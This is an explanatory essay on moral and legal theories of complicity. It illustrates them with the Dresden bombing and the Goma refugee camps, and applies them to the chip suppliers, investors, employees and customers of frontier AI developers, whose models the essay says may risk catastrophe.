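# Complicity of suppliers, investors and employees in collectively produced harm

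## What complicity is and who contributes to frontier AI

Complicity is responsibility for someone else's wrong through contributing to it or taking part in it. Whoever commits the wrong is the principal, and anyone whose goods, money, labour or purchases help the principal is a contributor. The standard example in criminal law is the getaway driver, but philosophers and courts have also asked whether bomber crews, aid agencies, chemical suppliers and pension funds are complicit in wrongs committed by others. The same question now arises for the people and firms that supply, finance, work for or buy from frontier developers (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general AI models).

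In everyday usage, "complicit" is a loose term. Francine Banner, who has practised and taught criminal law, notes that people apply it both to a company that dumps toxic chemicals and to an influencer who fails to post about an injustice. A definition that covers both is too broad to determine who is complicit. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity more narrowly, as a secondary and at least potentially causal contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. It treats complicity as a matter of degree, depending on how proximate, reversible and frequent the contribution is.

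### Complicity and its neighbours

Lepora and Goodin call people who carry out a wrong together co-principals, and each of them bears full responsibility for it. Two robbers who both point guns at the cashier are co-principals rather than each other's accomplices. Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that principals and accomplices both make a difference to the world, but accomplices make theirs through what the principals do. The getaway driver is an accomplice because the driving harms people in the bank only through the robbery.

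Philosophers disagree about whether failing to prevent a wrong can make someone complicit in it. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, holds that an accomplice must perform some contributing action, which excludes mere bystanders. Gardner thinks a failure to prevent can sometimes be enough, but usually isn't, for a practical reason. People can control their own wrongs better than other people's, and stepping in to stop someone tends to be more burdensome and less effective than refusing to help them. On either view, a company that sells chips to a developer bears more responsibility than one that merely failed to lobby against the developer.

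Gardner sets aside cases in which someone only benefits from a wrong. His example is a multinational that earns higher returns in a country because slave labourers built its roads and ports. The company may well be doing something wrong, but its profit did not help to bring about the slavery, because the roads already exist. The distinction between benefiting and contributing is less clear when the principal can count on the profit-taker in advance. A firm that promises to use the next road, knowing who will build it, contributes by giving the government a reason to build.

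Lawyers also distinguish complicity from vicarious liability, in which a person is liable for someone else's acts purely because of a formal relationship, as a commanding officer may be for subordinates. An accomplice's liability, however, arises from the accomplice's own intentional acts. Bazargan-Forward's *Complicity* (2017) describes this liability in Anglo-American criminal law as derivative, because it depends on the principal's. Complicity makes one person liable for a crime that another commits, such as robbery or murder, and is not a separate offence.

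### Four questions about any contributor

*Is the principal's conduct wrong?* If complicity is derivative, a contributor can be complicit only if the principal does something wrong. Suppose a shopkeeper sells a shotgun in the hope that the buyer will rob a bank, but the buyer only ever shoots clay pigeons. The shopkeeper's hope is ugly, but he is not complicit in a robbery, because none takes place. Bazargan-Forward argues that in many ordinary cases the derivative label is unnecessary, because someone who supplies a robber with a gun has culpably risked causing a robbery and is directly liable for that. Even so, supplying the gun is culpable because what it is likely to bring about is wrong, so it still matters whether the principal's conduct is wrong.

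*Does the contributor help?* A person can help wrongdoers without any agreement with them. In one of Bazargan-Forward's examples, a passer-by with a grudge against a bank sees a robbery in progress and distracts an approaching patrol car. The passer-by is an accomplice even though the robbers never learn of the help. In another of his examples, a villain asks criminals for donations to hire an assassin, and hundreds of small sums arrive, far more than the job costs. The murder would have happened without any single donation, yet it seems absurd to hold none of the donors responsible. Philosophers disagree sharply about what such cases show. Christopher Kutz's answer, which he built on a wartime case, rests on the donor's intention to take part.

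Complicity depends partly on what the contributor knows. A shop that sells rope to a stranger is in a different position from one whose customer has said he plans to harm someone with it. Some contributors fall between these cases because they suspect a harmful use, have heard rumours of one, or deliberately avoid finding out. According to Banner, it is an open question in accomplice law whether wilfully ignoring a problem can count.

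An accomplice need not intend to carry out the crime personally. A getaway driver, for example, intends to drive. There is no consensus on what else an accomplice must intend or know. In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), the American judge Learned Hand required that the accomplice act with the purpose that the crime succeed. Bazargan-Forward contrasts this with the view that knowing one's act will enable the crime is enough, and with the view that the required state of mind varies with the crime. The choice matters a great deal for commercial suppliers, because most of them want to be paid and have no wish for anything their customers do afterwards. A purpose test therefore clears nearly all of them, while a knowledge test does not.

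### When the wrong is a risk

Most of the cases behind these theories involve a harm that has already happened, such as the burning of a city or the deaths of prisoners. The most serious charge against frontier developers concerns a catastrophe that has not happened, in which AI systems that people can no longer control kill or disempower much of humanity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. If only the catastrophe itself would be a wrong, then nobody is complicit in it now, and nobody will be unless it happens.

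Exposing people to a risk can wrong them even when they come to no harm. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, discuss the standard example, in which a friend plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep, the chamber is empty, and you never find out. Most people think the friend has wronged you. They add a real case from Chandler, Arizona, where a self-driving car that Google was testing nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His mother complained that nobody had asked the family whether they wanted to be part of a beta test. Her complaint made sense even though her son was unhurt.

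Philosophers explain the wrong of imposing risk in several ways. Aaron James appeals to people's interest in controlling the dangers they face. Rahul Kumar argues that a reckless driver breaches what others are entitled to expect, which is that drivers will keep the risk within acceptable limits. John Oberdiek compares a risk to a death trap laid in someone's path, which diminishes their autonomy by removing safe options they could have chosen. Maria Paola Ferretti also counts lost options, but as a loss of freedom rather than autonomy. Maheshwari and Nyholm themselves locate the wrong in domination. In their view, anyone who can impose a risk at their own discretion, with no effective check, holds a power over others that is objectionable in itself, much as a slave's position is objectionable even under a kind master who never interferes.

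This cannot mean that all risk is forbidden. Driving to work and heating a house with gas both put other people in some danger. Steigleder points out in *Risk and Rights* that an unqualified right against risk would drastically restrict everyone's freedom, but that a theory of rights cannot treat risk to others as generally unobjectionable either. Smith (2024) reports in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that many philosophers accept some right of this kind, and that attempts to spell it out run into notorious puzzles. Whether a particular risk is justified seems to depend on how likely and how bad the outcome is, what good the activity does and for whom, and whether those exposed have agreed to the risk or can stop it.

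The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, puts frontier AI through this kind of test. He starts with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, saving five minutes at a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger refuses. A developer releasing a new model offers a far larger benefit, but it stakes some eight billion lives and has not asked their owners. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths:

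$$10^{-6} \times 8 \times 10^{9} = 8{,}000$$

Häggström looks for a threshold instead of relying on that figure alone, because multiplying a tiny probability by a vast loss is a disputed way to make decisions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts his own threshold at 2%. If the probability of extinction were lower than that, he would not halt AI development because of that risk, since AI might help humanity survive other dangers. Häggström replies that a threshold for one release cannot safely be reused for the next. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be $0.98^n$, which falls below one half at the thirty-fifth release.

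He asks for democratic consent, given by voters who understand the issue in elections where it is prominent, and he finds that nothing like this has happened. He does not require every individual's consent, because giving each person a veto, as medicine gives every patient, would prohibit any project that affects many people.

He concludes that the companies are exposing everyone to an unacceptable risk. This conclusion depends heavily on his own estimate of the danger, which is in double-digit percentages, and a reader who thinks the true figure is one in a billion can accept most of his reasoning and still reject it. Even readers whose estimates differ a good deal from his can accept his demand that developers show the risk to be small before they release a model. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) doubts that general intelligence is an evolutionary advantage in the long run and similarly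 argues that creating new general intelligences needs a positive justification, though it does not follow that anyone should prohibit it. Developers do offer a justification. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A stated purpose proves little, but this is the right sort of reason if the benefit is large enough and the risk small enough.

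Whether the developers are wronging anyone therefore remains in dispute, so judgments about their contributors have to be conditional. If a developer's risk-taking is justified, its chip supplier is not complicit in a wrongful risk, whatever the supplier believes. If the risk-taking is unjustified, it is already wrong, and contributors can be complicit in it now even if it never leads to harm.

Complicity can also depend on why the risk is wrong. Suppose a legislature gives a regulator the power to halt dangerous training runs, but the probability of catastrophe stays the same. On the domination account, the public's complaint becomes weaker because the developer no longer acts at its own discretion. If only the chance of death matters, the complaint is as strong as before. Selling chips to the developer could therefore be complicity on one account but not on the other.

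### The chain of contributors

A frontier model depends on many other people's decisions. These are easiest to trace for Anthropic, because its share sale in November 2026 required it to publish its accounts.

The chain begins with machines for making chips. The Dutch company ASML builds equipment that prints microscopic circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) explains that other firms then process the wafers and cut them into chips. *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the company had sales of about €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and expects its planned supply to fall short of AI-driven demand in 2027 and 2028. ASML is several steps away from any AI model, so its contribution is remote by Lepora and Goodin's measure, but the shortage suggests that its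 output limits how fast everyone further along the chain can expand.

Nvidia designs the chips on which developers train and run many of their models, and manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan make them. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) compares ten large American media and technology firms, among which Nvidia has the highest revenue per employee, at $7.2 million. This suggests that a fairly small number of people produce a very large share of what the industry depends on.

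Most developers rent at least some of their computing power from cloud providers. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed leases and other deals that commit it to spending $900 billion on computing and infrastructure in the coming years. Cloud provision is close to the principal's conduct, since the training happens on the provider's machines, and some of these arrangements are easy to reverse. Fried notes that either side can cancel Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, on 90 days' notice. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all investors in Anthropic as well as its suppliers and competitors, and nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their cloud marketplaces. Google is also a principal itself, since it owns Google DeepMind.

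Capital pays for the computing. According to Ortutay, Anthropic's offering raised $81 billion at $83 a share, and the company sold roughly 956 million of the 980 million shares. Anthropic therefore received about $79 billion before fees. The other $2 billion or so went to existing shareholders who sold the remaining shares. The company receives nothing from those sales, according to the registration statement, or from later trades between investors. So two people can own identical shares even though only one of them has given the developer any money.

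Employees use the money and machines to build models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) takes its headcount, as of 30 September, from the same filing. Employees contribute continually, but in very different ways. Some make the next model more capable, while others test whether it is dangerous. If the wrong in question is the risk itself, the testers may be reducing it, although good safety work can also make a release easier to defend.

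Customers are the last link in the chain, and their payments help fund the earlier ones. Fried reports that nearly 2,000 of them pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year, and the five largest supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Losing one of those five would hurt Anthropic, while an individual subscriber who cancels is closer to a single donor to the assassination fund.

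Contributors who come to think that a developer is doing wrong can respond in two broad ways, which the economist Albert Hirschman named in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). They can leave (exit), as when an engineer resigns, a fund sells its shares or a customer cancels, or they can stay and press the organisation to change (voice). Hirschman thought that managers pay more attention to people who could credibly leave.

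## The bombing of Dresden: taking part without making a difference

Each donor to the assassination fund could say that the murder would have happened without his money. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks that many of the worst harms in modern life are like this, and that ordinary ideas about responsibility fail to handle them. Kutz (2000) gave his answer in *Complicity: Ethics and Law for a Collective Age*, which uses the Allied bombing of Dresden as its central example.

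### The raids

At the start of 1945 Dresden had about 600,000 inhabitants and little war damage. Simms's *When infernal visions of hell rained from the night sky* (2006) reports that two waves of British bombers dropped more than 2,500 tons of bombs on the city on the night of 13–14 February. American aircraft joined the attack. For the raids up to 15 February, O'Hare's *Was Dresden a war crime?* gives figures of 772 bombers, more than 3,500 tonnes of explosives and incendiaries, and 25,000 dead. The firestorm sucked oxygen out of the air, so people suffocated in their shelters.

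Earlier estimates of the death toll were much higher. *Firestorm*, which covers the later legal debate about the raid, mentions an article by the international lawyer Blix that put the toll at 135,000. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Levine's account of a discussion with Kutz about the book, gives Kutz's figures as 1,000 aircraft, 8,000 crew, many thousands more people in planning and support, and 35,000 deaths. His argument works just as well if the toll was 25,000.

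The example depends on the raid having been wrong. In Kutz's view, the bombing did nothing to bring victory closer. The Wilson Quarterly's *Sifting Dresden's Ashes* points out that the city contained military targets and that the Allies attacked other German cities in much the same way that winter. A reader who thinks the raid was justified can still use the example by supposing it wasn't.

The fires in Dresden fed one another, and no crew could have prevented the firestorm by staying at base. Levine writes that exactly the same number of people would have died if 999 bombers had flown instead of 1,000. "Exactly" is probably too strong, since a single aircraft may have hit a house that the fire would have missed. Dividing 25,000 deaths among 8,000 airmen gives about three each, but it doesn't follow that any airman could have saved three people by refusing to fly.

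Philosophers call a harm overdetermined when there are more causes than were needed to produce it. Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, gives a small-scale example in which three people stab a victim. No single wound is enough to kill, but any two are, so the victim would still have died if any one of the attackers had not taken part. If these facts excuse one attacker, they excuse all three, and nobody is responsible for the death.

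### The Complicity Principle

Kutz traces the problem to two assumptions that most people grow up with. According to the Individual Difference Principle, a person is accountable for a harm only if their actions made a difference to whether it occurred. The Control Principle makes people accountable only for events they could have brought about or prevented. Under either principle, no rank-and-file airman over Dresden is accountable for the harm.

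In the chapter *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, Kutz (2000) draws a general conclusion from the two principles. Groups and institutions consist of individuals, so if no individual makes a difference, no one is accountable for what they all do together. This is overstated for the commanders, who could have called off the raid, but it fairly describes what the principles imply for everyone below them.

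Kutz replaces them with what he calls the Complicity Principle. Under this principle, the basis of people's accountability for what others do is their intentional participation in the wrong those others do or the harm they cause. The object of their accountability, or what they are accountable for, is the harm or wrong "we do together, independently of the actual difference I make".

This does not mean that each airman killed 25,000 people, and Levine thinks nobody should accuse them of homicide as individuals. But they have a lasting moral connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa lacks, and it calls for regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps work for peace with post-war Germany. An airman who said he didn't care what had happened, because he hadn't affected the number of deaths, would be morally defective. Levine adds that Kutz still holds people specially accountable for harm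 they cause directly, with complicity as a further layer of accountability.

### Intending to do one's part

The principle depends on what counts as intentional participation. Kutz calls the relevant intention a participatory intention and explains it with two friends who plan a picnic. One buys the cheese and the other buys the wine. The friend buying the cheese has an ordinary intention of her own, which is to do her part of something they are doing together. Her part is whatever she ought to do for the picnic to happen. In Kutz's terms, she is the exclusive author of the cheese purchase, and both friends are inclusive authors of the picnic. She has still taken part even if the cheese turns out to be mouldy and nobody eats it.

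Other philosophers set stricter conditions for collective action. Michael Bratman, as Lawson explains, requires each person to know of the other's intention and to hold his own partly because of it. Kutz requires only that people's goals overlap, so that at least one outcome would satisfy all of them. He keeps the requirement low on purpose, because a stricter one would excuse too many criminals whose organisations deliberately keep them ignorant of one another's jobs, and too many subordinates who say they were only doing their own.

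A person can also do their part without wanting the result. A navigator might have loathed the Dresden raid and hoped that cloud would send the bombers home, yet still plotted a course to Dresden and corrected it when the wind pushed the aircraft off. Neither he nor anyone else could explain those actions without mentioning the raid, and that is enough for a participatory intention.

Kutz applies the same reasoning to reluctant employees. One of his characters, Miriam, has pacifist leanings but works in a university laboratory on technology that the American Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. Another character, an engineer, designs control modules for a company whose products include land mines. He need not intend the sale of any mine, let alone the civilian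 deaths that follow, but he does intend to do his part in producing what the company sells.

One objection is that Kutz's account puts everyone on the same level. If the engineer, the vice-president for sales and the clerk who ships the boxes all have participatory intentions, each is accountable for the whole. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that, read strongly, Kutz's account would let us blame any one bomber for the destruction of Dresden. A later chapter of Kutz's *Complicitous Accountability* (2000) treats participation as only a threshold. Anyone who crosses it is accountable in some form, but the appropriate response depends on that person's position and on who is responding.

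Lawson is more definite and asks how closely a job ties someone to the group's goal. The vice-president has to care whether customers buy mines, and may have to praise how destructive the mines are, while the clerk only has to get packages delivered. This seems better than measuring how much each of them causes, because most people would blame the vice-president more even if the clerk worked twelve-hour shifts and the vice-president only made occasional decisions. Lawson would consider how much each person did only after settling what kind of role they had.

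### Harm without a group

Traffic fumes damage the climate, but each motorist drives for his own reasons and nobody coordinates the harm. Kutz calls this an unstructured collective harm. In the chapter *Problematic Accountability*, he accepts that polluters, unlike the bombers, do not intentionally take part in a collective act, so the usual basis for his principle is missing. He discusses such harms separately, along with cases in which someone helps a wrongdoer without meaning to promote the wrong.

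Lawson thinks Kutz concedes too much here. In the motorists' case, as in the bombers', the harm is serious but no individual makes a difference to it, so a principle designed to solve that puzzle ought to cover both. He therefore requires knowledge instead of intentional participation. On his version, people are accountable for what others do when they knowingly contribute to a harmful outcome that results from everyone's contributions, even if they have no common goal. Lawson accepts that this implicates a great many people. He answers that remote contributors are blameworthy only in a minimal sense, and that someone with a family and few other job options may be fully justified in staying at the mine company.

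The problem is the word "contribute". Kutz can use intentions to say who belongs to the group, without mentioning causes. Lawson drops the shared intention and also says that the actual difference a person makes is irrelevant, which leaves little to distinguish a contributor from a well-informed bystander. In Levine's example, everyone drives too fast on the Washington Beltway and about one person a day dies, but an average driver makes the road no more dangerous, and slowing down would make it slightly more so. It is hard to say whether a driver who knows all this and keeps up with the traffic contributes to the deaths unless we ask what the driving causes, and Lawson had hoped to set that question aside.

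### Does an accomplice have to cause anything?

John Gardner thinks that every accomplice makes a difference and that Kutz abandoned causation too quickly. He agrees with the English rule that assistance makes someone an accomplice only if it actually assists. Suppose a woman lends a burglar tools and he uses them, though he could have got in without them. Her loan doesn't add to the number of burglaries, but Gardner thinks it still changes something, because a burglary she helped with has replaced one she would have had no part in. The two don't cancel out, since she has to answer only for the first. In her defence, she can cite the burglary that never happened only if she lent the tools in order to prevent it.

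Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replied that someone can change a detail of a crime without helping to cause it. If someone gives a murderer a red shirt to wear instead of a green one, the murderer wears red, but the shirt does not help to kill anybody. Kutz says that to find out whether help was a cause, we should imagine taking it away, leaving everything else as it was, and see whether the crime still happens.

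Kutz then looks for accomplices who fail this test. Larkin, the defendant in a 1987 New Zealand case, overheard men at a party talking about robbing a liquor store. By his own account, he went to stand watch outside without telling them. He arrived after the break-in was over, so the appeal court convicted him only as an accessory after the fact. Kutz changes the story so that Larkin arrives in time, but one of the robbers' friends shouts a warning a split second before Larkin can. Kutz still thinks Larkin is an accomplice, even though he has affected nothing and the robbers don't know he exists.

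An Alabama case from 1894 is more borderline. A man named Ross had seduced the sister-in-law of a judge, Tally, and her brothers set out to kill him. Tally telegraphed the operator not to deliver a message warning Ross. The court held that Tally's help counted if it deprived Ross of "a single chance of life", even if nobody could show that he would have taken the chance. Kutz concludes that help is enough if it could have mattered. Causation still has a place in his theory, because lawmakers should punish the kinds of conduct that tend to help criminals, but it need not be present in each case. He had in mind the American government lawyers who wrote memoranda after 2001 defending abusive interrogations, which officials might well have carried out anyway.

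Dresden supports Kutz less well than Larkin does. Suppose the firestorm required at least 600 aircraft and 1,000 flew. Any 600 of them would have been sufficient, and each aircraft in such a group is necessary to the group's sufficiency, because 599 would have been too few. One of the two leading theories of causation that Kutz describes defines a cause as a necessary element in a set of conditions that is sufficient for the result. He warns that both theories have difficulty with overdetermined events, but in this simple case it seems clear that every crew whose bombs fed the fire was among its causes, even though no single crew made a difference to whether it happened. Someone can therefore insist that accomplices must be causes and still hold the airmen accountable.

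Kutz and Gardner disagree about a crew whose bomb doors jammed over the city. Kutz would count them with the other crews. Gardner would have to say that they tried to take part and failed, unless they helped in some other way, perhaps by drawing anti-aircraft fire away from another aircraft. Kutz seems right that a jammed door does not put them in the same position as the man in Iowa. But Gardner can agree, because he accepts that a failed attempt to help may be wrong in itself.

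### A judge in the SS

Herlinde Pauer-Studer criticizes how Kutz establishes that someone has a participatory intention at all. Kutz says that Miriam cannot psychologically sustain the claim that she only works in the lab. In *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), Pauer-Studer answers that some people can. If a person is good enough at deceiving herself, there may be no tension in her mind.

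Pauer-Studer looks at professional roles instead. A basketball player who rejects the game's rules stops being a basketball player. Professions also have standards that define success, and for a court the standard is justice. On her account, someone can be complicit when he defends himself by claiming a role he cannot coherently hold, because his own institution makes the role's defining standard impossible to meet.

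Pauer-Studer's example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS's internal courts who took considerable risks to prosecute corruption and unauthorised killings. He arrested the head of the Gestapo at Auschwitz for 2,000 murders and persuaded an SS court to issue a warrant for Adolf Eichmann, though only for misappropriating diamonds. He was shocked when he discovered the extermination of the Jews, and he knew he could not prosecute Hitler or Himmler, who were behind it. After the war he presented himself as a judge who had pursued justice. Pauer-Studer replies that no SS court could aim at justice in a state that had abolished basic rights, and that Himmler allowed Morgen's main trial to deter camp commandants from corruption. She thinks an account based on participatory intentions misses all this, because Morgen had no such intentions towards the SS's notorious crimes and his attitude to the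 organisation kept changing.

Kutz has a good reply, which is that a participatory intention does not require approval. Morgen meant to do his part in running the SS courts, and he did it, whatever he felt about the SS at any given time. The harder question is which collective act to hold him accountable for. He certainly took part in running the courts, but it is less clear that he took part in the murders, since he was investigating some of the murderers. Pauer-Studer can reach a verdict without settling this, but her test works only on people who describe their own role in flattering terms. A guard who says he is there for the pay has claimed nothing that the SS could make incoherent. Her account therefore works better as a supplement to Kutz's than as a replacement.

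### An engineer, a chip seller and a saver

Suppose a frontier AI developer is wrongly exposing the public to danger. An engineer who keeps its training runs going plausibly has a participatory intention, because she adjusts settings and restarts the run when machines fail, and those actions make sense only as part of building the model. She would still have that intention if she feared the result, or if a colleague would do the same work after she left.

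Her position differs from the motorists', even though the danger is nobody's goal, because a company trains and releases a model by concerted action, and Kutz holds participants accountable for the harms that arise from companies' concerted acts. Rival developers have no joint plan, so any extra danger that comes purely from their racing each other looks more like traffic fumes, and the Complicity Principle does not straightforwardly apply to it.

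The chip seller resembles the gun dealer in Kutz's example of a bank robbery, from the chapter *Acting Together*. The getaway driver knows he is taking part in a robbery, though not that the target is a bank. The dealer who sold the shotgun failed to check his customer's police record. The driver is doing his part in the robbery, whereas the dealer, though careless, had achieved his own aim once the customer paid, whatever the gun was for. A firm that sells chips to anyone with the money is in much the same position, and may have no participatory intention. That could change if it designed chips around one developer's next model and timed its deliveries to the training schedule, because its staff would then be working towards the same goal as the developer's. For Lawson, it is enough that the seller knowingly contributes, and Lepora and Goodin do not require a shared purpose either.

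Someone saving for retirement through an index fund almost certainly lacks the intention. The fund buys shares in every company on a list, and the saver may not know that the developer is among them. She has no task in building the model and shares no goal with its makers. Levine holds people morally answerable when they choose to buy shares in a company whose negligence kills, even if they had no reason to know about the negligence, but the saver did not choose to buy shares in the developer.

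## Aid workers in Goma: contributing without sharing the purpose

Kutz's theory fits people who do their part in a shared project, even reluctantly, better than it fits people who help a wrongdoer while pursuing a different aim of their own. In 1994, for example, doctors and nurses came to the Rwandan refugee camps to treat the sick, but their work also strengthened men who had organised a genocide. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and the philosopher Robert Goodin conclude that the aid agencies were complicit but were right to help anyway, at least while cholera was raging.

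### Who ran the camps

Between April and July 1994 soldiers and Hutu militias killed between 800,000 and a million people in Rwanda, most of them Tutsi. A Tutsi-led rebel army then drove out the government responsible. Its officials and soldiers fled abroad and took hundreds of thousands of Hutu civilians with them, some under threat and others in fear of reprisals. Between 14 and 17 July, at least half a million people settled in and around Goma, just inside Zaire. In *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995*, Binet (2026) tells the story of the camps from MSF's archives and prints the organisation's internal quarrels at length.

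Cholera broke out within days. A survey at Katale, one of the Goma camps, found that 8.3% of the people there had died in 20 days, a rate of 41 deaths per 10,000 people per day. Many aid agencies arrived, and at first few of their staff thought much about who was in charge.

The officials who had directed the genocide ran the camps. In the Tanzanian camps, which filled up first, the agencies had grouped refugees by home district, which kept the old mayors in power. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, paid some of them $24 a month as assistants. Leaders drew up the food distribution lists and padded them. At Katale the lists had 220,000 names, but an aid coordinator estimated the population at no more than 140,000, so over a third of the rations were for people who did not exist. One refugee in ten there was malnourished. Around Bukavu, further south, the leaders collected food for 350,000 people,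 although MSF counted 280,000.

Stolen food helped the defeated army recover, and the army used the camps to train for a return to Rwanda. Militiamen killed refugees who wanted to go home, sometimes in front of aid workers.

### Leaving and staying

MSF is a federation of national sections that each decide where to work. On 14 October 1994 the sections' coordinators met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to lobby governments for six weeks and then reassess. Without waiting for the reassessment, the French section's board voted on 28 October to leave all the camps within a month. Its teams left Bukavu on 18 November and Tanzania by the end of December. A press release of 14 November called it ethically impossible to go on "aiding and abetting the perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide".

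The French section's programme manager, Dominique Martin, told a colleague that theft was secondary, because even with an honest census the leaders would still control the refugees and gain the appearance of legitimate authorities from MSF's presence. He added that MSF had no mandate except the one it gave itself, so it was free to refuse. The French had also waited until the worst of the medical emergency was over. By mid-November the death rate in the Belgian section's camps was 1.1 per 10,000 per day, which a doctor there described as typical for Africa.

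The Belgian, Dutch and Spanish sections stayed. Wouter Kok, who coordinated the Dutch work in Tanzania, argued that judges should decide who is guilty, and that an aid agency must not use food or medicine to punish people. Other Dutch staff pointed out that their patients were mostly women and children and that MSF did not hand out the food. The Belgian coordinator in Goma thought that leaving would abdicate responsibility for the refugees. He wanted to stay, fight for a census and gradually loosen the leaders' hold, which he called humanitarian resistance. The Dutch section also needed people in the camps to gather evidence, and on 10 November it published a report on the abuses.

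Staying achieved something. By May 1995, according to the Belgian section's own review, there had been a partial census and less aid was going missing. But nobody had separated the leaders from the other refugees, and the UN Security Council had shelved a plan for an international force. The French section's departure had not dislodged the leaders or moved the Council to act either. Fewer than 10,000 Rwandans went home between December and July. In August 1995 the Belgian and Dutch boards voted to leave too, though the Dutch kept working near the town of Uvira, where health was still precarious. The Dutch board's reasons were close to those the French section had given the previous autumn.

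### Contributing from the outside

The French section's press release used the language of accomplices, but nobody at MSF wanted the militias to succeed. Lepora and Goodin think this does not matter. On their account a person is complicit if three conditions hold:

- The person does something that contributes to a wrong, and does it neither by accident nor involuntarily.
- The person knows, or could and should have known, that the act contributes.
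- The person knows, or could and should have known, that what the other party is doing is wrong.

They disagree with Kutz, who requires a participatory intention. They think he conflates participating in a project from the inside with contributing to it from the outside. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door has contributed to the troop's project without joining the troop. If the project were wicked and the donor knew it, the donation would still need defending.

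Lepora and Goodin argue for the low threshold using the example of someone who hands Sam a match, knowing that Sam will use it to kill a man. The helper intends only to hand over a match. Lepora and Goodin reply that once the helper knows the plan, Sam's intention taints the act of helping him, and the helper cannot separate the act from that intention by thinking about something else. This is persuasive for the match, which has no other use in the story. But a sack of flour in Goma fed hungry children as well as soldiers, and there the taint looks more like one consideration among several. Lepora and Goodin treat it roughly that way, since crossing the threshold means only that a person has "a case to answer", and the person may have a good answer.

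### Conspirators, connivers and the rest

The wrong Lepora and Goodin identify is the leaders' use of civilians as a human shield, which protected the leaders from punishment and attracted aid they could steal. The agencies were not complicit in the genocide itself, which had ended before the Goma camps opened.

The army commanders who devised and ran this scheme were its principals. Lepora and Goodin count conspirators and colluders as co-principals. Conspirators share in making a wrongful plan, and colluders help to carry one out under a secret or unspoken understanding. The book's example of colluders is the self-proclaimed government in exile, which profited from the camps. Reagle's summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, also lists a robbery gang's getaway driver as a co-principal, although criminal lawyers would usually call him an accomplice.

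Conniving and condoning are weaker. Conniving means letting a wrong pass in silence, and condoning means forgiving it. Either becomes complicity when it encourages more wrongdoing, for instance when thieves steal again because they know a witness won't report them. If it has no effect, it may be shabby but is not complicity. Lepora and Goodin interpret a nurse's remark, "I close my eyes and I treat people", as connivance. Their example of condoning is an American ambassador who wanted Rwanda's new government to share power with the exiled army leadership.

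The agencies as organisations contributed to the wrongdoing rather than just ignoring it, because they brought in supplies and knew where some of them went. Lepora and Goodin also decline to call them collaborators, a word they reserve for people who fit their conduct to the wrongdoer's plan, as Zaire's government did when it let the soldiers in with heavy weapons. They put the agencies in the residual category, complicity simpliciter, which covers knowing contributions that have no more specific name.

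This may be too kind. Elsewhere in the book, Lepora and Goodin allow that a person can follow a plan while only grudgingly accepting it, and distributing food from the leaders' lists seems to fit that description. Jean-Hervé Bradol, a French programme manager whom Binet interviewed, said the sections that stayed spoke of resisting from within, but he saw it as collaboration. The label matters less than it seems, though, because Lepora and Goodin mainly want to measure how much blame a contribution deserves.

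### The formula

Lepora and Goodin make the blame for a complicit act a function of four factors. Reagle sets it out as an equation:

$$CB = (RF \times BF \times CF) + (RF \times SP)$$

*CB* is the *pro tanto* blameworthiness of the complicit act, meaning how blameworthy the act is for its contribution alone, before weighing the good it also did.

*BF*, the badness factor, is how bad the principal's wrong is, regardless of how much blame the principal deserves. Suppose Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots another woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim's act is worse than Sam's threat, but Sam can deserve more blame because Jim acted under duress.

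The responsibility factor (*RF*) depends on whether the contributor acted voluntarily, knew about the contribution and knew that the principal's conduct was wrong. Culpable ignorance counts as well as knowledge. If any of the three is missing altogether, responsibility is zero.

*CF*, the contribution factor, is the most complicated. Its main ingredient is centrality, which measures how much the wrong depends on this particular help. Lepora and Goodin list the ways in which the wrong might come about, weight each by its probability, and ask what share of the total needs the contribution:

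$$\text{centrality} = \frac{\text{probability of the routes that need this help}}{\text{probability of all the routes}}$$

Contributions also count for more when they are hard to reverse or proximate, meaning that few later choices or accidents stand between them and the wrong. An agency can stop delivering flour next week, but UNHCR could not legally take back the refugee status it gave to everyone who entered the camps, including killers. Helping to make the plan, or adjusting one's conduct to keep it working, also makes a contribution count for more.

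Lepora and Goodin also apply centrality to the bombers of Dresden. They assess a contribution by what people could expect beforehand, so an act that made no difference in the end may still have been "potentially essential". Each shot by a firing squad is potentially essential in this sense, because the other rifles might have jammed.

*SP*, or shared purpose, is how far the contributor wants what the principal wants. It depends on how much their aims overlap, how strong the shared aim is and how far it guides what the contributor does.

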